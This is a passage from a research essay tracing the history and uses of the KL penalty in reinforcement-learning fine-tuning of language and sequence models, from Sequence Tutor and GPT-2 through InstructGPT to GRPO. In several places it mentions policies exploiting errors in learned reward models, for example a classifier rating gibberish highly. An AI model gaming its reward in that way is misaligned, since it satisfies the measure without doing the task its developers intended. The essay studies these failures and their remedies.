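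The two summarization systems used no KL penalty and had much less need of one. One built a summary by choosing sentences from the article, so every sentence was already fluent. The other used a selector to choose sentences and a pretrained network to rephrase them, and reinforcement learning changed only the selector. Neither system could learn to write strings like "easily easily easily", whatever the reward.

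Some hand-made constraints served as a prior. The first system received a bonus of 0.5 for each sentence it took from the first three in the article. The team chose that value by looking at the summaries. The second system had to stop adding sentences when its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference.

Three readers rated the second system's summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating was 1.75 when the system was trained on ROUGE and 2.20 when it was trained on the learned reward (p = 0.0057). The frozen rephrasing network still made mistakes that the selector could not correct. In one article, the boxer Pacquiao promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

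Böhm and colleagues restricted what reinforcement learning could change, while Ziegler and colleagues let it change every weight but added a KL penalty for diverging from the original model, ρ. The second approach is far more general, since it works for any text ρ can generate. In practice, though, the GPT-2 summariser chose sentences to copy, much as Böhm and colleagues' system did.

### The same term in later systems

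In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with larger models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained their labellers closely and collected comparisons in large batches, which raised agreement between labellers and researchers to 77% when choosing between two summaries. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time when the model was trained on these comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on human-written summaries.

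Stiennon and colleagues used the same reward formula, with that kind of supervised model as ρ. They gave only two of the three purposes for the KL penalty, which were to act as an entropy bonus and to keep outputs close to those the reward model had seen in training. The third was no longer necessary because labellers now judged the whole summary, including how well it read. They also used a separate network for PPO's value function, which estimates future reward. In a shared network, updates to the value function could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training, even with a KL penalty.

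*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, which applied the method to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. It charged the KL penalty at every token, and gave over-optimisation of the reward model as the reason. The penalty did not prevent the model from getting worse at some standard language tests, so the team added a second term:

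E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))] + γ E[log π(x)]

The last average is over text from the original pretraining data, and γ is its weight. The objective therefore combines the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a frozen model, with the older likelihood term from translation and summarisation, which keeps it close to a data set. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. Adding the pretraining term made little difference to their preferences.

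Protecting the reward model has become the most common of the purposes given for the KL penalty in 2019. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same objective and explains that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit its errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes the penalty as a way to keep the model close to a training distribution.

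According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. The same work cites a finding that the penalty lets a policy earn more of the learned reward at a given divergence, but no more of the true reward that the reward model is meant to predict. If so, the penalty matters mainly as one way to control how far the policy moves.

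### The Bayesian reading

Researchers had used the penalised objective for years before Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 that it is better understood as Bayesian inference, with ρ as the prior. The mathematics was already familiar from control theory. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on agents whose weights are not accessible, restates the proof and notes that it is the same as the standard justification of variational inference, which approximates a posterior with a simpler distribution.

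Korbak and colleagues' new contribution was to use the result to divide fine-tuning into two problems. Modelling is defining the distribution a developer wants, and inference is finding a way to sample from it. This split helps classify the problems with GPT-2. The gap between the trained policies and the theoretical optimum was an inference failure, which more training reduced. More training would not have fixed the reversed reward, a modelling failure, because it would only have approximated the wrong distribution more closely. The copying was also mainly a modelling failure, because the labels did not express what the researchers meant by a good summary.

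It also connects fine-tuning to methods that don't change the model's weights. If a developer wants text without curses, a program can sample from ρ and discard any output that contains one. The remaining outputs keep their relative probabilities, as they would at the optimum of a KL-penalised objective with a very small β and a reward for clean text. The estimate of the optimum in the GPT-2 experiment used the same idea, but weighted each output instead of keeping or discarding it.

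Korbak and colleagues went further and suggested that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argued that maximising reward without a KL term produces a degenerate model, while some divergence-minimising methods that are not reinforcement learning work well. Their example is Generative Distributional Control, which minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, from the target distribution to the policy, and gets comparable results.

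The argument is strong as a description of the optimum but weaker as an account of actual training, which usually stops well short of it. If stopping early at a chosen divergence works about as well as an explicit penalty, a run can avoid degeneration without a KL term in its objective. It is also debatable whether the pretrained distribution is worth preserving for its own sake. Someone who wants ten different answers to a question could reward each answer for differing from the others, which is more direct than staying close to a model of web text.

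The paper acknowledges two gaps. The Bayesian view does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, as other researchers had found. It also offers little help in choosing settings such as β, because the posterior is well defined for every value of β and Bayes' rule does not determine how strongly a developer should trust a reward model.

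### Rewards that a program can check

Developers of recent reasoning models, such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have often dropped the penalty on tasks where a program can check the answers. The program doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from ρ, so the most common reason for the penalty mostly no longer applies. Dropping it also avoids running a second large model on every output.

The penalty also depends on the length of the output, because divergence adds up across tokens. In the GPT-2 sentiment task, 10 nats of divergence were spread over 24 tokens. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens and differs from ρ by only 0.01 nats per token would accumulate 100 nats. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the penalty would be 10 points with β = 0.1, as in the news summaries, and 0.1 points with β = 0.001. A coefficient suited to short continuations can therefore prevent a model from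 learning to reason at length, which is consistent with the loss of accuracy at a coefficient of 0.04 in the PrAg-PO experiments.

Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting without a KL penalty, which also supports dropping it. But the checker covers only the answer, and the penalty's other two purposes from 2019 still apply to the rest of the output. For example, some models mix languages in their reasoning, a failure of coherence that no answer-checker would detect. A penalty can also make training more stable, although it lowered performance in the terminal experiments by Lambert and colleagues and in the PrAg-PO experiments.

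The case for removing the KL penalty is therefore strongest when the checker is reliable and nobody needs to read the reasoning. It is weaker for tasks like those GPT-2 learned in 2019, where a network still has to predict what people would prefer.

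## How the cases compare, and who drew on whom

Between 2016 and 2020, six groups of researchers trained a sequence model on a reward while keeping it close to a frozen model. Jaques and colleagues did this with melodies and molecules, and Jaques later led a team that did it with chatbots. Olivecrona and colleagues built REINVENT, and Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2. Havrylov and Titov used the game with 128 photographs, Lee and colleagues used the translation game, and Lazaridou and colleagues used the cartoon scenes. The groups' formulas are nearly the same, but they used different frozen models for different reasons.

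| Case | Reward | Frozen model | Does it see the input? | Entropy term | Reason given | Run without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melodies, 2017 | Hand-written music rules | The network before fine-tuning | No separate input | In two of three algorithms | Incomplete reward, variety | Yes, but listeners never heard it |
| Molecules, 2017 | Chemistry scores | The network before fine-tuning | No separate input | Unclear which algorithm | Incomplete reward, variety | No |
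| REINVENT, 2017 | A scoring function | The network before fine-tuning | No separate input | Yes | Fewer hand-written rules, less simple molecules | Yes |
| Photograph game, 2017 | The receiver's choice | A language model of captions | No | Yes | Messages closer to natural language | Yes |
| Chatbots, 2019 | Signals in users' messages | The chatbot before fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Overestimated values, realism, variety | Yes |
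| Translation game, 2019 | Probability of the correct German | A separate English language model | No | Yes, with its own weight | Messages that stay in English | Yes |
| GPT-2, 2019 | A reward model | GPT-2 before fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Range of the reward model, coherence, entropy | Only with a sentiment classifier as reward |
| Cartoon game, 2020 | The listener's choice | The captioning model before fine-tuning | One of the two pictures | Yes, plus a further bonus | Language drift | Yes |

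### What the frozen model could see

A frozen model that receives no input, as in the photograph and translation games, can penalise broken English but not a fluent message with the wrong meaning.

A frozen model that receives the input can penalise a wrong meaning only to the extent that it assigns the right one a higher probability. In the cartoon game, the captioning model was not given the second picture, so it could not distinguish a caption that singled out the first from one that fitted both. GPT-2 received the whole prompt, but most of its summaries were inaccurate before fine-tuning, so staying close to it could not make summaries accurate. The fine-tuned model became more accurate by moving away from the original and copying more of the source text.

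### How much entropy each objective rewards

The formula from the translation game, ρ^(b/a) exp(r/a), covers the other cases, where b is the weight on log ρ and a is the weight on entropy. The weights are equal in a KL penalty. In the log-prior version of *Sequence Tutor*, a is zero, so that version favours a single output.

Lazaridou and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the full KL penalty whenever they trained with REINFORCE, which made a larger than b. If the bonus had the same weight as the penalty, the exponent on ρ would be one half, and a caption 100 times less probable than another under ρ would be only 10 times less probable at the optimum, for the same reward. Any such bonus offsets part of the penalty on odd wording, which may help explain why this speaker still drifted a little.

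Direct evidence about the entropy term is mixed. It clearly helped in the REINVENT experiment on sulphur, made no significant difference to listeners in the melody study, and worsened results in Lu and colleagues' version of the translation game.

### Different problems behind the same penalty

The melody reward was incomplete, while the chatbots' main problem was that the network overestimated the value of replies missing from the recorded conversations.

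The communication games had a different problem, which was that the reward didn't depend on whether a person could understand the messages. Picking the right photograph was the actual aim, and in the photograph and cartoon games the agents and their training partners did better without the penalty.

These differences affect what could replace the penalty. New trials or labels can correct a bad estimate, but they can't fix a reward whose designers left out something it should measure. Freezing the listener prevents a private code between speaker and listener, but a model that writes stories has no listener.

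When fine-tuning GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues worried about both kinds of fault in the reward. Keeping the policy where the reward model is valid later became the standard reason for the KL penalty, but in 2019 it had the least direct support. The team published no run that used a reward learned from people without the penalty. The nearest evidence was that the sentiment classifier classified gibberish as a positive review with high confidence.

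### From control theory to GPT-2

The citations show a clear route from the control literature to language-model fine-tuning. *Sequence Tutor* cites Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and Fox, and thanks Greg Wayne, Sergey Levine and Timothy Lillicrap for discussions of reinforcement learning and stochastic optimal control. In July 2019 the chatbot paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, cited the control literature and *Sequence Tutor*. Two months later, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they used a KL constraint "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019)" to keep the fine-tuned model from drifting too far from the pretrained one.

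Ziegler and colleagues may have taken the reasons for the penalty, as well as the formula, from *Way Off-Policy*. That paper explains that the log ρ term favours choices that are realistic and likely to be in the recorded data, while the entropy term maintains variety. Ziegler and colleagues write that the penalty encourages coherence, keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and acts as an entropy bonus. The two lists match almost item for item. But Ziegler and colleagues do not credit the reasons to anyone, and other researchers could have reached the same list by splitting the penalty into its two terms.

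None of the four control theorists appears in the GPT-2 paper's reference list, where "KL-control" occurs only in the title of *Sequence Tutor*. In one respect, though, the GPT-2 work was closer to the original theory than the melody work was. Ziegler and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so a reward at the end of a text counts in full for its first token. The optimum over whole texts therefore matches the one in the work by Kappen and colleagues. The melody team's lower discount factor had ruled out that match.

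The reward model came from Christiano and colleagues' work on games and robots, and Christiano also co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. In *Way Off-Policy*, Jaques and co-authors had cited that earlier work as an example of asking people to give feedback by pressing a button, and argued that this approach does not scale. By September, Christiano and the OpenAI team had combined this kind of feedback with Jaques's penalty.

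The rule for adjusting β probably has another source. Lambert points out that the original paper on proximal policy optimization included a version that doubled or halved a KL coefficient to keep the divergence near a target. Ziegler and colleagues used that algorithm and cited its paper, though not for this rule. Their rule is gentler, changing β by at most 2% per update. The earlier rule also measured divergence from the previous policy. If they did adapt it, the GPT-2 penalty combines a frozen reference from Jaques's work with an adjustment rule from methods that update the reference during training.

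### Language drift as a parallel line

Havrylov and Titov cite neither Jaques nor the control theorists. They proposed the penalty as a way to make messages resemble natural language, then interpreted it through variational autoencoders, citing a 2014 paper on them. The one personal connection is Shixiang Gu, who co-wrote *Sequence Tutor* and the chatbot paper and also helped invent the Gumbel-softmax method that Havrylov and Titov used to train their sender. But that method concerns gradients through discrete choices, and nothing suggests that they got the KL penalty along with it.

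Lee and colleagues credit Lewis and colleagues' negotiation paper with showing that pretrained agents diverge from human language. They also cite Havrylov and Titov, but only in a list of work on languages that emerge between agents, and without mentioning the KL penalty. They do not cite Jaques or the control theorists. So even within research on communicating agents, the idea of adding a language model to the objective did not clearly pass from one paper to the next.

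Lee and colleagues suggested that their approach could help fine-tune a large pretrained language model, such as GPT-2, to optimise a high-level reward, for example how engaging a chatbot is. Their paper came out in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's paper on fine-tuning GPT-2 with a high-level reward, and neither paper cites the other.

Ziegler and colleagues cite none of the papers by Lewis, Lee, or Havrylov and Titov. A missing citation is weaker evidence than a citation would be, and they may well have heard of the Facebook negotiators, which newspapers around the world had covered two years earlier. They also use the word "drifting", but that is an ordinary word for the problem. Havrylov and Titov's work also shows that researchers can easily arrive at the penalty from a different starting point. On this evidence, research on language drift was a parallel line of work that other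 people later connected to the 2019 penalty, not a source of it.

Lazaridou and colleagues partly connected these cases in 2020. They credit Havrylov and Titov with the KL penalty and Lee and colleagues with the concept of language drift. They cite the GPT-2 paper only as an example of learning from human rewards, and do not cite Jaques. These choices are odd because Lazaridou and colleagues used a copy of the policy before fine-tuning as their frozen model, as the GPT-2 paper did, while Havrylov and Titov used a separate language model.

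By 2023, Noukhovitch and colleagues were treating the loss of English between two translation agents and the loss of abilities in a fine-tuned language model as versions of one problem. Their 2022 paper has KL regularisation in its title as a remedy for language drift, and in 2023 they tested Elastic Reset on the translation game as well as on GPT-2 and LLaMA.

### What later accounts get right and wrong

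On Talk RL in 2023, the host suggested to Jaques that the 2019 chatbot work was really reinforcement learning from human feedback "under the hood". Jaques answered that OpenAI, unlike the chatbot team, trained a reward model on people's comparisons, an idea Jaques traced to the 2017 work on games and robots. Without such a model, the chatbot team could learn only from the rewards attached to recorded replies.

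Jaques thought there was a good argument that reward models scale well, because developers can use them to score as many new samples as they like. The documents support Jaques's account that the KL penalty came through her work but the reward model did not.

In the interview, Jaques said that optimising molecules only for ease of synthesis would produce long chains of carbon, and presented the KL penalty as a way to combine that reward with the data. In the 2017 paper, however, the chains came from exploiting a different score, logP, and the team dealt with them by adding a rule against long runs of carbon.

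Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names optimal control, economics and philosophy among the fields from which the method grew. The regularisation chapter of the online RLHF Book gives a more specific history, in which researchers first applied the KL penalty to dialogue agents and it then became a core technique for fine-tuning pretrained models.

In the 2026 lecture on the same subject, Lambert cites a paper for each of these two stages: "dialogue agents (Jaques et al., 2017)" and then "fine-tuning pretrained models (Jaques et al., 2020)". In the lecture's reference list, the 2017 paper is *Sequence Tutor*, which was about music and molecules and has "fine-tuning" in its title. The 2020 paper is the follow-up study of chatbots. The two descriptions would be roughly right if swapped, although the 2020 work also fine-tuned a pretrained model.

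The mistake hides that Jaques and colleagues first wanted the penalty because their rewards were incomplete, and only later used it against overestimated values. It also dates the fine-tuning of pretrained models to a year after Ziegler and colleagues did it with GPT-2. Dialogue could be said to have come first, but because of a different paper. In June 2016, five months before RL Tuner, Li and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for replies that were probable under a frozen model, though this was only a log-prior reward.

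Lambert also says that the first paper on fine-tuning language models from human feedback "did not fix β". This is true of the story tasks, where the program adjusted β, but the summarisation runs used fixed values.

Recent papers sometimes give preventing language drift as a purpose of the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites the GPT-2 paper for the KL term and says that the term mitigates drift, over-optimisation of the reward and catastrophic forgetting. It gives citations for the last two problems but not for drift. Aaron Courville co-wrote both this paper and Lu and colleagues' earlier work on the translation game, which may be where the phrase came from. Preventing drift is a reasonable description of what the penalty does, since Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term for coherent stories, but they did not use that vocabulary in their 2019 paper.

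Drift has since also come to mean the gap between the policy being trained and the slightly different version that generated the data. Lambert explains that this gap is now the pressing problem in training agents that take many turns. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 are trained without a KL penalty toward a reference model, but their training ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions. This is closer to the step limits in trust region policy optimization than to anything in Jaques's papers.

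### A changed formula under the old citation

The penalty itself has also changed in many programs. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β log(π/ρ) from the reward. GRPO, the algorithm behind many reasoning models, usually adds a different estimate to the training loss and differentiates it directly. Let u be ρ/π for the token that the policy sampled. The estimate is

u − 1 − log u

The average of u over the policy's own choices is 1, so the first two terms cancel on average and leave the KL divergence. However, *A Comedy of Estimators* contains a proof that the gradient is biased. With the preceding text held fixed, the average gradient at each token is

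−Σ ρ ∇ log π

which is the gradient of KL(ρ, π), the divergence in the opposite order. Putting log(π/ρ) in the loss in the same way is worse still, because its average gradient is zero. That version adds noise to training and, on average, no penalty at all.

The same paper compares these choices on mathematical reasoning, using models with seven and eight billion parameters. Putting log(π/ρ) in the loss made training unstable, and moving GRPO's estimate into the reward made it collapse. GRPO's usual arrangement was stable despite its bias. The 2019 arrangement, with log(π/ρ) in the reward, was the only one of the four with an unbiased gradient, and it produced better models on the training task and on others. Code whose KL penalty is credited to the GPT-2 paper may therefore not optimise that paper's objective.
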